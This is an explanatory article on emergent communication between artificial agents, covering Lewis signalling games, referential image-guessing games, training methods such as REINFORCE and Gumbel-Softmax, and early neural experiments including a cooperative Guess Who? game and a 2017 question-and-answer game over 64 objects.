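# Emergent dialogue in image-guessing games and multi-modal referential games

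## How agents can come to share signals without being taught them

Emergent communication is the study of how artificial agents develop their own signals while working on a shared task. Many of its experiments are guessing games about pictures. One agent sees a picture, a second agent must identify it, and the two can exchange only symbols that mean nothing at the start. In some games one agent sends the other a single symbol, while in others the guessing agent asks questions and the other answers, which produces a rudimentary dialogue. In *Emergent Language*, a survey of 181 publications, Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) use "emergent" for communication that develops through interaction without explicit programming.

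A much older puzzle lies behind these experiments. People could not have agreed on the first word meanings, because reaching an agreement already requires language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes Bertrand Russell on the absurdity of "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" resolving to call a cow a cow. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described how signals could acquire meanings without such an agreement.

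### Lewis's signalling game

In Lewis's example, a sexton can see whether the British soldiers are staying home, coming by land or coming by sea. Paul Revere must raise the right alarm but can see only the church tower, where the sexton hangs zero, one or two lanterns. The signals work because the sexton's rule for hanging lanterns matches Revere's rule for interpreting them. One lantern has no natural connection to a march overland, so a different pairing of lanterns and routes would have worked equally well.

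The general game has a sender, who observes the state of the world, and a receiver, who observes only the sender's signal and then acts. Both earn 1 if the act suits the state and 0 if it does not. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, lists every rule available in the smallest version, with two states, two signals and two acts. A sender's rule assigns a signal to each state, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 rules. A receiver's rule assigns an act to each signal, which gives another 4, and hence 16 pairs. If the two states are equally likely, the pairs succeed at these rates:

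| Sender's rule | Receiver: signal 1 → act 1, signal 2 → act 2 | Receiver: signal 1 → act 2, signal 2 → act 1 | Receiver: always act 1 | Receiver: always act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 → signal 1, state 2 → signal 2 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| State 1 → signal 2, state 2 → signal 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always signal 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always signal 2 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Only two pairs of sender and receiver strategies always succeed. Each pair forms a code, and swapping the two signals throughout one code produces the other, with the same payoff, so nothing about signal 1 makes it the right signal for state 1. The sender and receiver must use the same code, because they fail in every round if they use different ones.

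In the bottom two rows, the sender gives the same signal in both states. The receiver learns nothing from it, and any act it chooses suits only one state, so the pair succeeds half the time if the states are equally likely. Skyrms, in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, considers a world in which one state occurs 90% of the time. A receiver who ignores every signal and always acts for the common state is right in 90% of rounds, although no information has passed. To interpret a high score in a guessing game, one therefore needs to know what the players would score without signals.

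### How a code can arise

Lewis assumed that the players choose their rules rationally and with common knowledge of the situation. According to *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Skyrms replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning, so agents can play the game without reasoning about each other.

Agents need very little to come to share signals, as an urn model described in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) shows. The sender has one urn for each state, which starts with one ball for each signal. The receiver has one urn for each signal, which starts with one ball for each act. Each player draws at random from the urn that matches what it has observed and, if the round succeeds, adds another ball of the kind it drew. Suppose that in state 1 the sender happens to draw signal 2 and the receiver happens to respond with act 1, so the round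 succeeds. The sender's urn for state 1 now holds two balls for signal 2 and one for signal 1, which raises the chance of signal 2 in that state from 1/2 to 2/3. The receiver's response to signal 2 shifts in the same way, so the players are now more likely to repeat a success they first reached by chance.

This kind of process does not always end in a perfect code. With two equally likely states, almost every starting population reaches one of the two perfect codes in a standard evolutionary model, where strategies spread in proportion to their payoffs. With three states, 4.7% of runs in simulations by Kevin Zollman that Skyrms reports settled into partial pooling, where one signal covers two states and the pair succeeds in only two thirds of rounds. Skyrms, who in 1996 had called the emergence of meaning "a moral certainty", withdrew the claim. People behave in a broadly similar way. In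 *David Lewis in the Lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues (2015) found that small groups quickly settled on signal meanings in the simple game, but did so less often with more than two states or with states of unequal probability.

Theorists also disagree about how players settle on one code. Lewis thought that they begin by chance, by agreement or with whichever option stands out, and then follow precedent. Skyrms held that chance is enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Robert Sugden objects that learning from past rounds already requires shared standards about which patterns to carry forward. This objection seems to apply to learning models as much as to people. Two neural networks with the same design, or the same ready-made image features, start out treating the same pictures as alike, which helps them coordinate.

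Sugden's point thus applies to machines as well as to people, and it bears directly on games about pictures.

### From signals to reference

A referential game is a signalling game in which the receiver has to pick something out. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a game in which the experimenters draw a target and a number of distractors from a collection of objects. The sender sees the target and composes a message. The receiver gets the message and the candidates, which are the target and distractors mixed together, and chooses one. Both agents earn 1 if the receiver chooses the target and 0 otherwise, so neither can gain by misleading the other. With five candidates, blind guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

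Denamganaï and Walker (2020), in *ReferentialGym*, sort the game's many variants by a few design choices. The sender may see the distractors or only the target. The receiver may have to choose without replying, or it may send messages back over several rounds (a multi-step game). The two agents may have the same kind of input or different kinds, such as a picture for one and a text for the other (a multi-modal game). The plain one-round version remains in use, and *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) treats it as a standard benchmark.

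Researchers usually restrict messages to short strings from a fixed set of symbols, partly because words are also discrete. The restriction also forces the sender to select what to convey about the picture. With a wide, continuous channel, the sender could transmit its entire internal representation of the picture, and the two agents would effectively be one large network.

One yes-or-no answer divides the possibilities into two groups, and each further answer can divide every group again, so $n$ answers distinguish at most $2^n$ cases. Three answers can distinguish up to 8 cases, and ten can distinguish up to 1,024. For messages of $L$ symbols from a vocabulary of $V$, the limit is $V^L$.

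Agents may use far fewer messages than the limit allows. Lazaridou and colleagues gave theirs 100 symbols and at most two symbols per message, enough for about 10,000 messages. On average the agents used only 31 messages for 363 concepts, yet they succeeded in 92% of training rounds. This is partial pooling again, but it is hard to see from the success rate because the receiver only had to separate the target from four distractors. If the 31 messages had covered equal shares of the concepts, at least one distractor would have shared the target's message in only about one round in eight.

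### Learning through a symbol

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation. A program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. A sampled symbol interrupts this calculation because it can't change gradually. A tiny change in one of the sender's weights may raise a symbol's probability from 0.50 to 0.51, but the receiver still gets either the same symbol as before or a different one. Backpropagation therefore can't be used to calculate how changes in the sender's weights would alter the receiver's error.

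The policy gradient method called REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets round this by working on the probabilities. Let $p(m)$ be the probability that the sender produces message $m$, and $R(m)$ the average reward that follows. The expected reward is $\sum_m p(m)R(m)$, and its gradient with respect to the sender's weights is

$$\sum_m p(m)\,R(m)\,\nabla \log p(m).$$

This is an average over messages, so the agents can estimate it by playing. They sample a message, observe the reward, and multiply that reward by the gradient of the message's log-probability.

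Suppose a sender can describe a picture with one of two symbols, A and B, each with an adjustable score of 0. The softmax, the usual way to convert scores to probabilities, gives each symbol a probability of 0.5. The sender produces A, the receiver picks the target, and the reward is 1. The gradient of $\log p(A)$ is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ for A's score and $-0.5$ for B's. With a step size of 1, the scores become 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of A for that picture rises from 0.50 to about 0.73. Real systems take much smaller steps. If the receiver had chosen wrongly, the reward of 0 would have left the scores unchanged. Many systems therefore subtract a typical reward from the actual one before updating the scores. With 0.5 subtracted, the same failure would have lowered A's probability to about 0.38.

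REINFORCE is noisy because a receiver that guesses blindly among five candidates is right one time in five, and each lucky guess makes the sender more likely to repeat whatever symbol it produced. *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (2017) accordingly describes the receiver as relatively easy to train and the sender as the real challenge. The main alternative is the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation, in which the sender passes on a smooth approximation of a single symbol during training, so that backpropagation can train the sender too. *EGG* (2019), a software toolkit for these games, supports both methods and a hybrid that trains the receiver by backpropagation and the sender by REINFORCE.

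### Grounding and compositionality

A successful code carries information about the target, but it may still be unlike language. Researchers often look at two properties to judge how language-like a code is.

The first property is grounding, a stable link between a symbol and something perceived. *Visually Grounded Language Learning* (Suglia, Konstas and Lemon, 2023) traces the idea to Stevan Harnad, who asked in 1990 how symbols could get meaning from anything but other meaningless symbols. His example leads to the second property. Someone who has learned from experience what "horse" and "stripes" refer to could recognise a zebra at first sight from the description "horse with stripes", because the description inherits the grounding of its parts.

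A signalling system is compositional when the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. Freeborn's example has two attributes, colour and garment. Suppose the first symbol is A for a dress and B for a suit, and the second is 1 for red and 2 for blue. A red dress is then A1, and agents that have never seen a blue suit could still call it B2. Researchers check for this ability with held-out tests, which use objects or combinations absent from training.

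Swapping the two messages for suits, so that a red suit is B2 and a blue suit is B1, gives a code that still identifies all four items perfectly. In this code, the symbol 1 means red after A but blue after B, so it has no meaning of its own. Perfect scores on familiar items therefore cannot show which of the two codes the agents use.

Even when each symbol in a code carries its own information, the receiver may not learn to use the symbols separately. Freeborn argues that in standard signalling models the receiver learns a separate response to each whole message, as if A1 and A2 had nothing in common. If the second symbol is missing, the receiver also loses the information in the first, so it can't even infer "some kind of dress". To fix this, Freeborn proposes a receiver that learns from each symbol separately. Human learners in comparable experiments do not have this problem.

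### What "without supervision" covers

In this literature, signals are untaught if nobody tells the sender which symbol goes with which picture or tells the receiver what a symbol means. Lazaridou and colleagues describe a strict case in which "the only supervision used is communicative success". In one of their two studies, the agents learned to see from raw pixels by playing the game.

Other experiments give the agents more to start with. Lazaridou and colleagues point out that several earlier games used pretrained visual input, which already encodes the objects present and their properties. When the pretraining used labelled photographs, agents that come to use one symbol for cats and another for cars have attached symbols to a distinction people had already drawn.

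In some games, the listener is also given the right answer during training. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), the training error compares the listener's output with the true answer, while the speaker learns by a REINFORCE-like rule. A wrong guess therefore produces a correction towards the right answer, whereas a reward of 0 would show only that the guess was wrong. The messages are unlabelled in both cases, but learning from reward alone is much harder.

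### Vocabularies before deep learning

Agents built shared vocabularies well before researchers began using neural networks in these games. In the 1990s the Belgian researcher Luc Steels developed a family of "language games". In the simplest, the naming game, agents attach words directly to objects. A speaker without a word for an object invents one, and a hearer who does not know the word adopts it. As agents repeatedly play with different partners, the population gradually settles on the same names.

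The guessing game is harder, because the agents must also work out what a word picks out about an object. 

*The Guessing Game*, a page from the VUB AI Lab in Brussels, where Steels worked, describes the rules. Two players look at a board of shapes. The speaker chooses one and says a word that should distinguish it from the rest, and the hearer points to its guess. If the guess is right, both score. If it is wrong, the speaker points to the shape it meant, and both can revise their ideas about the word. So these agents, too, were shown the right answer after a failure, but they were never told what a word meant.

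The agents began with no vocabulary or categories, and the categories they formed could be quite unlike those of English. The laboratory gives the example of "malewina", which might mean roughly "high up, at the far left and not very red".

The Talking Heads experiment ran this game on a large scale from 1999 to 2001. Steels reports in *The Talking Heads experiment* that software agents moved over the Internet between robotic bodies in Antwerp, Brussels, Paris, Tokyo, London and other places, and built a new shared vocabulary to describe the scenes in front of them. Members of the public could join in and influence the language. More recently, *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) uses a version of the pointing game with populations of neural agents and cites 1999 work by Steels and Frédéric Kaplan among its precedents.

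The researchers who prepared the first neural picture games treated Talking Heads as both a precedent and a warning. *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016), a report on pilot experiments, noted that the robots' language had little resemblance to any human language. It concluded that agents meant to talk with people would need some tie to natural language beyond success in the game.

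## The first neural picture games, 2016: one symbol, then yes-or-no questions

The pilot experiments in *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* used about the simplest possible picture game, with two pictures and a one-symbol message. Later that year, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), two of whom had worked on the pilots, returned to the game with photographs of 463 kinds of object in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*. They wanted to know whether neural networks could learn to play it, and whether the symbols would come to stand for anything a person would recognise, such as animals or vehicles.

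### Two pictures and one symbol

In each round, the program picks two photographs of different things and marks one as the target. The sender sees both, with the target always first, and chooses one symbol from a vocabulary of size $K$, either 10 or 100. The receiver gets the symbol, sees the photographs in random order, and guesses which is the target. The payoff is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise, and random guessing succeeds half the time.

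The 463 concepts, such as cat, apple and car, came from a list that psychologists had sorted into 20 broader categories. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, supplied 100 pictures of each. Instead of pixels, the agents received a list of numbers that VGG, a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, computed from each picture. Lazaridou and colleagues tried two such lists, one with 4,096 values from VGG's second-to-last layer and one with 1,000 values from its last layer, one for each class VGG was trained to recognise.

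They also tried two sender designs. The "agnostic" sender reduces each picture to 50 learned features, places the two sets side by side and computes a score for every symbol from all 100 values. Nothing in this design pairs a feature of the target with the same feature of the distractor, though the sender could in principle learn to compare them. The "informed" sender has this comparison built in. It applies small filters to the target's and distractor's values for one feature at a time, then computes its scores from the results.

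The receiver turns the symbol and both pictures into lists of 50 numbers. It multiplies the symbol's list by each picture's, number by number, and adds up the products. It is more likely to choose the picture with the larger total. The two agents share no weights and learn by REINFORCE, with success in the game as the only feedback.

Because both agents see the same two photographs, they could succeed by coordinating on an incidental detail, such as the brightness of the background. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which the agents see different photographs of the same two concepts. If the target is a dog, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. The table gives the results of both versions with the 4,096-value lists.

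| Photographs | Sender | Vocabulary | Symbols used | Success | Purity | Purity above chance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Informed | 100 | 38 | 100% | 41% | 23 |
| Same | Informed | 10 | 10 | 100% | 32% | 17 |
| Same | Agnostic | 100 | 2 | 99% | 19% | 15 |
| Same | Agnostic | 10 | 2 | 99% | 21% | 15 |
| Different | Informed | 100 | 43 | 100% | 45% | 21 |
| Different | Informed | 10 | 10 | 100% | 37% | 19 |
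| Different | Agnostic | 100 | 2 | 92% | 23% | 7 |
| Different | Agnostic | 10 | 3 | 98% | 28% | 12 |

"Purity" measures how well the symbols match the 20 human categories. Concepts form a group if the sender uses the same symbol most often for them, and purity is the share of concepts that belong to the most common category in their group. If one symbol covers eight mammals and two vehicles, and another covers five fruits and five tools, purity is 13 out of 20, or 65%. Some matches occur by chance, so the last column shows purity minus the purity expected from randomly reassigning the symbols.

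The agents clearly learned the game, but it is less clear whether they learned anything like words. The agnostic senders best illustrate why.

### Why two symbols were enough

An agnostic sender with two symbols succeeded in 99% of rounds when both agents saw the same photographs. Two fixed names could not achieve this. Suppose one symbol means "living" and the other "non-living", and each fits half of the pictures. In half of all pairs, one picture is living and the other is not, so the symbol settles the matter. In the other half, both pictures fit the symbol equally well and the receiver has to guess. The success rate is then

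$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 0.75,$$

and any other division of the pictures into two named groups does no better. Lazaridou and colleagues thought that the two-symbol senders had arrived at a noisy version of the distinction between living and non-living things. Such a pattern may well be present in the senders' choices, but it cannot account for most of the gap between 75% and 99%.

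The researchers had already found a better explanation in the pilot. Both agents see both pictures, so the sender only has to signal how the target compares with the other picture. If the agents have settled on brightness, for example, the sender can use symbol 1 when the target is brighter and symbol 2 when it is darker. This rule works for almost any pair, and neither symbol names anything. When the researchers examined the weights of pilot agents restricted to two symbols, they found rules of this type, based on low-level values in the picture's list of numbers. They called this "cheating" but granted that it is the most efficient way to communicate with only two symbols.

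To detect such rules, they checked each symbol for referential inconsistency. A symbol is inconsistent if the sender uses it to pick out picture X in one pair and also uses it in another pair where X is the distractor. "Red" should not be inconsistent, because if X is red, the word can't distinguish another picture from X. With a vocabulary of two symbols, both were inconsistent in all three of the pilot's datasets. With a vocabulary of 100, between 0% and 5% were. *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* notes that people use relative descriptions too. For example, the Mona Lisa is "the smiling one" next to a frowning face, but not next to a broad grin.

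Senders with more symbols may also have relied on comparison. If ten names divided the pictures evenly, both pictures in a pair would share a name one time in ten. The receiver would then have to guess, so it would succeed in about 95% of rounds overall. The informed senders with ten symbols reached 100%, so they too must have relied on comparison in at least some rounds. Success rates alone don't show whether the senders that used 38 or more symbols did the same, because that many names would bring the rate within about a point and a half of 100% even without comparison.

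Lazaridou and colleagues showed the agents different photographs to push them towards more general meanings, and report a small rise in purity as evidence that this worked. The rise mostly disappears once chance is subtracted. Of the table's four combinations of sender and vocabulary, purity rose further above chance only for the informed sender with ten symbols, from 17 points to 19, and moved closer to chance for the other three. Bouchacourt and Baroni later found, in *How agents see things* (2018), that agents trained on either version of the game could even communicate about images of random noise.

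The game gave the agents little reason to communicate more. *A Combinatorial Approach to Neural Emergent Communication* (2024) argues that the pictures in a game determine how much a message has to contain. If the target is a red triangle and no distractor is red, one symbol for "red" is enough. If the distractors include a red square and a blue triangle, the sender needs to convey both properties. When there is only one distractor and it always shows a different kind of object, the receiver needs only one well-chosen difference.

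### Pulling the symbols towards English

The researchers ultimately wanted agents that could talk with people, so they tried tying the symbols to English. The sender switched at random between playing the game and learning to label photographs with 100 English object names, spending half its time on each. The two tasks shared the layer that reduces a picture to its features, and each of the 100 symbols corresponded to one of the names, but the game did not require the sender to use the symbols with those meanings.

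The sender largely adopted the names anyway. It used 88 symbols, more than in any earlier run, and purity rose to 70%, which is 37 points above chance. In 632 test pairs, the target was something the sender had learned to name, and it sent the right name in 47% of them, against 1% by chance. That is a large effect, but in more than half of these pairs the sender used some other symbol. The receiver usually still picked the target, as success in the game remained perfect.

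A follow-up tested whether people could understand the symbols. The sender learned the same 100 names but played the game with different pictures, cut from photographs of everyday scenes. For nearly 300 pairs that the agents had got right, the researchers replaced the symbol with its English name and asked ten people per pair which picture the word fitted better. Only 8% of the pairs came with human descriptions that contained any of the 100 names, so in most cases the sender had no exact word for what it saw. People still chose the target 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

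Some of the successes looked like figures of speech. The sender produced "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten people picked the right picture. For a patch of land it produced "fence", and eight out of ten did. Lazaridou and colleagues compare this to the way people extend a word to something associated with it. There may be a simpler explanation. Photographs of dolphins usually include the sea, so a network trained to label them may respond to the water as much as to the animal. In either case, the sender learned the English meanings from the labels and only used them in the game.

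In *Word Representations for Emergent Communication and Natural Language Processing*, Kågebäck (2018) raises a similar doubt about the experiments without English names, because VGG had been trained on labelled photographs. Kågebäck had already worked on a picture game that used no pretrained network and let the receiver ask questions.

### Guess Who? with invented questions

In the board game *Guess Who?*, each of two players has a secret character from a set of 24 drawn faces. The players take turns asking yes-or-no questions about appearance until one can name the other's character. In *Learning to Play Guess Who? and Inventing a Grounded Language*, Jorge, Kågebäck and Gustavsson (2016) turned this into a cooperative game in which one agent only asks, the other only answers, and they win or lose together.

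The asker sees two or four of the 24 faces, and the answerer sees only one of them, the target. The asker sends one of two, four or eight words that start with no meaning. The answerer replies with one of two symbols, which can be called yes and no. With two faces the asker gets one question and answer, and with four it gets two. The asker then guesses the target, and the payoffs are again 1 or 0.

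The answerer sees only one picture, so it cannot compare two, as the two-symbol senders did, and reply "the brighter one". It has to judge its face by some standard that does not depend on the other candidates. The asker sees the candidates but isn't told which one the answerer has, and it has to choose a word whose answer would tell them apart. If one candidate is bald and the other has long red hair, a word that has come to mean something like "dark hair?" may get the same answer for both, while a word that means "any hair?" will separate them.

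The agents also had to learn to process images, because they received the faces as 32 × 32 pixels without the help of a network trained on labelled photographs. They therefore had to learn any link between a word and a facial feature by playing the game.

#### How the agents learned

Each agent is a recurrent network, so it carries an internal state from one step to the next. At every step it combines this state with the picture, its partner's latest message and its own last action. The state serves as a memory, so the asker can use the first answer when choosing the second question, and the answerer can use the first question when interpreting the second.

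The asker chooses its guess by Q-learning. Its network estimates the reward for guessing each candidate face. The asker usually picks the face with the highest estimate, but 5% of the time it picks at random to keep exploring. Suppose the network estimates 0.6 for the third face, and the asker picks that face and gets a reward of 1. The squared error is $(1-0.6)^2 = 0.16$, and the network adjusts its weights to bring the estimate closer to 1.

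The agents also have to learn what to ask and how to answer. For this, Jorge and colleagues adapted a method from *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016). During training, the asker sends a list of proportions instead of a single word, say 0.7 of word 1 and 0.3 of word 2, and the answerer sends a similar mixture of yes and no. Because these proportions can change gradually, backpropagation can follow the error in the asker's guess back through the answer to the answerer's weights, and then through the question to the part of the asker that produced it. After training, each agent sends only its highest-scoring word.

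Passing gradients between agents can work much better than trial and error. In one of Foerster and colleagues' games, two agents each see a handwritten digit and must identify the other's digit from four one-bit messages, enough to tell ten digits apart. Agents that passed gradients to each other learned a binary code for the digits, while agents that learned their messages by trial and error failed at the task.

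Nobody labels the messages in this kind of training. When a guess is wrong, the answerer receives a correction computed inside the asker's network, which shows how a slightly different answer would have changed the error. Human speakers don't get this kind of correction, and Kågebäck concedes that using it is biologically questionable, but adds that human listeners do give speakers some feedback about whether they have understood.

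The agents in Jorge and colleagues' *Guess Who?* game share no weights, which makes them more independent than those of Foerster and colleagues, who had found that the digit games went best when both agents used the same weights. The messages are also closer to words, with a separate slot for each word instead of a binary code.

#### Noise that forces a choice of word

Agents trained with continuous messages can lose distinctions they depend on when they switch to single words at the end of training. With two words, a difference of 0.4 between their scores gives proportions of about 0.60 and 0.40, and a difference of 0.85 gives about 0.70 and 0.30. On a noiseless channel, the asker could use one mixture for "does he have a beard?" and the other for "is she wearing a hat?", and the answerer could learn to tell them apart. Once the asker has to send only its highest-scoring word, both mixtures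 become word 1, and the answerer can no longer tell which question was asked.

Foerster and colleagues dealt with this by adding random noise to the messages during training. Suppose the noise on each score has a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two scores then varies by about 1.4 from one message to the next, which is enough to obscure the contrast between 0.4 and 0.85. With a difference of 8, the share of word 1 still stays above 0.99 in more than 99% of messages. So the asker does best to commit almost entirely to one word, and little changes when discrete words replace the mixtures.

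Jorge and colleagues found, however, that with too much noise the agents might never learn anything, and with too little they did very well in training but badly when they had to use discrete words. They therefore raised the noise steadily during training, from a standard deviation of 0.1 to 1. The agents could then find a useful code while the channel was still clear, and the growing noise gradually made the code discrete. Jorge and colleagues compare this to a person learning a foreign language, who at first needs quiet surroundings and later can follow the radio.

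They compared the rising noise with constant levels of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 in the game with four faces and two words. The agents trained with rising noise learned faster and reached higher final scores than all the others. However, according to *Emergent Quantized Communication* (2022), the Gumbel-Softmax method became the usual way to train discrete messages in this field instead.

### How well two words can do

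With so few words, even perfect players must sometimes guess, and Jorge and colleagues worked out how often. Suppose the vocabulary has two words, A and B. Every face has a yes-or-no answer to each, so there are four possible patterns: yes–yes, yes–no, no–yes and no–no. The best code spreads the 24 faces evenly, six to each pattern.

The target then shares its pattern with 5 of the other 23 faces. If the asker's second face is one of those 5, neither word separates the two and the asker is right half the time. If it is one of the remaining 18, at least one word gets different answers for the two faces, and an asker that picks this word is always right. The highest possible average score is

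$$\frac{18}{23} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{5}{23} \approx 0.89.$$

If the asker had only one word, it would have no choice of question. The 24 faces would fall into two groups of 12, and by the same reasoning the ceiling would be $\frac{12}{23} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{11}{23} \approx 0.76$. A score well above 0.76 therefore shows that the asker is choosing its question to suit the faces in front of it. With four words, there are 16 patterns for 24 faces, and the ceiling rises to about 0.99. With eight words, every face can have its own pattern.

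For four faces and two rounds, Jorge and colleagues assume that A and B mean the same in both rounds. The asker should then ask one in the first round and the other in the second, since repeating a question would be a waste. It learns the target's pattern and has to guess among the candidates that share it. There are $\binom{23}{3} = 1{,}771$ ways to choose the three distractors. In 816 of them, no distractor shares the target's pattern and the asker is certain to be right. In 765 one distractor shares it, in 180 two do and in 10 all three do, which leaves the asker with a chance of one half, one third and one quarter respectively. The average is

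$$\frac{816 + \frac{1}{2}\cdot 765 + \frac{1}{3}\cdot 180 + \frac{1}{4}\cdot 10}{1{,}771} \approx 0.71.$$

This ceiling holds only if each word means the same thing in every round. If A can mean one thing in the first round and something else in the second, the agents can divide the faces more finely and score higher.

### What the agents achieved

With two faces and two words, the trained agents came close to 0.89, and with four or eight words they passed it. The asker had therefore learned to pick questions that suited the two faces, and the agents were using their two words about as well as possible.

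Jorge and colleagues sampled games from a two-word model and found the expected weakness. Two of the faces got the same answers, no to A and yes to B. When a game included both faces, the asker always guessed the same one, so it lost whenever the other was the target.

With four faces, a larger vocabulary still gave a higher score, but the differences were small. Four or eight words allow a much better score than 0.71 in principle, so something other than the number of words seems to have limited the agents' score, perhaps the difficulty of learning two linked questions at once. Training was also sometimes unstable. In the first version of the paper, which gives medians over twelve runs, one run with four words never did better than blind guessing, and three others learned a partly successful code and then lost it.

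In the same version, Jorge and colleagues reported that some two-word runs with four faces scored above 0.71. They concluded that the agents had learned to interpret a word differently depending on the round or the earlier question. A cleverer order of questions cannot explain these scores, because an asker with two words of fixed meaning can do no better than ask both.

The agents could have memorised a set of only 24 faces, so the researchers repeated the four-face game with CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, using vocabularies of 8 and 16 words. The scores were similar to those with the drawn faces. They were also very similar for the photographs used in training and the 10% held back, so the agents could apply their words, whatever they meant, to people they had never seen.

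It is harder to say what the words did mean. Jorge and colleagues sorted the 24 faces by the answers they received and suggested that word A was roughly a question about whether the top of the head was very light or very dark. They also drew a map that placed faces close together if they tended to get the same answers, and similar-looking faces mostly ended up as neighbours. Kågebäck later described such a map as divided mainly by hair colour, with hats, glasses and darker skin in more or less recognisable regions.

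These interpretations come from looking at the faces and finding a description that fits. A person who looks at two groups of a dozen faces will nearly always find one. A network that works from 32 × 32 pixels may instead be responding to the average brightness of the upper half of the image, which hair, hats and baldness all affect. That would still be grounding, but in brightness rather than in the concept of hair.

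### Is it a dialogue?

Jorge and colleagues describe the exchange as an interactive conversation, and Kågebäck calls it "stateful dialog". According to Kågebäck, theirs was the first deep reinforcement learning model whose agents were shown quantitatively to perform better by carrying information from one step of a conversation to the next.

In a model trained on CelebA with a vocabulary of eight words, the researchers kept the faces and the first question the same and changed only the first answer. The asker's second question changed in 93% of cases, so it was not working through a fixed list.

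Questions that depend on earlier answers are useful even when all words have fixed meanings. Suppose two of the four candidates wear hats, and one of those two also has glasses. Of the two without hats, one has a beard. An asker that first asks about hats should then ask about glasses if the answer is yes and about beards if it is no. An asker that must choose both questions in advance would need a second question that divides both pairs, and there may not be one.

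In the game with 24 faces, four candidates and eight words, Jorge and colleagues also trained some answerers without a memory, so they responded to the second question without any record of the first. Pairs with these answerers scored lower on average over six runs.

The forgetful answerer could no longer treat the same word differently in the two rounds. The asker still had its memory, and could still ask about glasses after a yes and beards after a no. The lower score therefore points to the value of words with shifting meanings, which Jorge and colleagues compare to homographs such as "rock", a stone or a kind of music. They present the result more broadly, as a benefit of interactive communication.

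Shifting meanings also make the 93% harder to interpret. Suppose the asker always asks about glasses in the second round, and both agents take word 3 to mean glasses after a yes and word 5 to mean glasses after a no. The word would change with the first answer, but the question would stay the same. Telling this apart from a real change of question would require comparing how the answerer sorts all the faces in response to word 3 after a yes and to word 5 after a no.

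In ordinary *Guess Who?*, words keep their meanings throughout the game. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025), language models play it in English with 100 characters and eight questions, and "Is your character wearing a hat?" means the same in the first round as in the eighth. The agents' invented words had no fixed meanings, and the agents had no incentive to fix them, because a word earned more points if both agents changed its meaning in the same way between rounds.

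The exchange between Jorge's agents is a dialogue in the limited sense that each agent's message depends on the other's last one and both agents use the history. The answerer never asks anything, the number of rounds is fixed, and neither agent can signal that it has not understood. The answerer's memory was one obstacle to invented words acquiring steady meanings, so researchers working on similar games removed it in 2017.

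## Invented questions and answers, 2017: when symbols acquire stable meanings

Nobody could say with confidence what the invented words in the *Guess Who?* game meant, because faces have no agreed list of features. Two overlapping research teams then studied a simpler game in 2017, replacing pictures with objects that have exactly three properties. This let them list every object and check what the agents sent for each one.

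### A world of 64 objects

Each object has one of four colours (red, green, blue or purple), one of four shapes (square, triangle, circle or star) and one of four styles (dotted, dashed, filled or solid), which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 objects. The answerer, A-BOT, gets the object. The questioner, Q-BOT, gets the task of reporting two of the three attributes in a given order, such as shape and then colour. The six possible tasks and 64 objects make 6 × 64 = 384 combinations.

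The questioner sends one symbol and the answerer replies with one. They do this twice, and the questioner then guesses the two values. If the task is to name the shape and then the colour, and the object is a red filled square, the right guess is "square, red".

Each agent has information that the other needs. The questioner doesn't know the object, and the answerer doesn't know which two attributes matter for the task. If the answerer knew the task, it could send the two values without being asked, and the game would be Lewis's signalling game, in which information flows one way. But the questioner's knowledge of the task matters only if the answerer can't describe the whole object in two symbols.

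The researchers had already divided objects into attributes, giving the answerer colour, shape and style as three separate inputs. The agents therefore only had to find symbols for these attributes, without learning to recognise them visually.

### Three questions and four answers

In *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017) used this world to check their method before moving on to photographs and English. In pilot runs, the size of the answerer's vocabulary was crucial. With 64 or more symbols, the answerer ignored the question and sent a single symbol that identified the whole object.

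They therefore gave the questioner three symbols, X, Y and Z, and the answerer four, 1 to 4. Two answers from four symbols make only 4² = 16 sequences, too few for 64 objects but exactly enough for the 16 combinations of any two attributes. The answerer can't describe the whole object, so it has to find out which two attributes the questioner needs.

The agents learned by Q-learning, as the asker in *Guess Who?* did when choosing a face, but each agent used a table instead of a network. The table held an estimate of the reward for every action in every situation. A right guess earned 1 and a wrong guess −1. During training, each agent took the action with the highest estimate 60% of the time and tried another action the rest of the time. Das and colleagues updated one agent at a time while the other stayed fixed.

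The agents soon played perfectly, and their code was easy to read. The questioner sent X to ask about colour, Y about shape and Z about style. The answerer replied to X with 1 for purple, 2 for green, 3 for blue and 4 for red, and it had similar sets of answers for shape and style.

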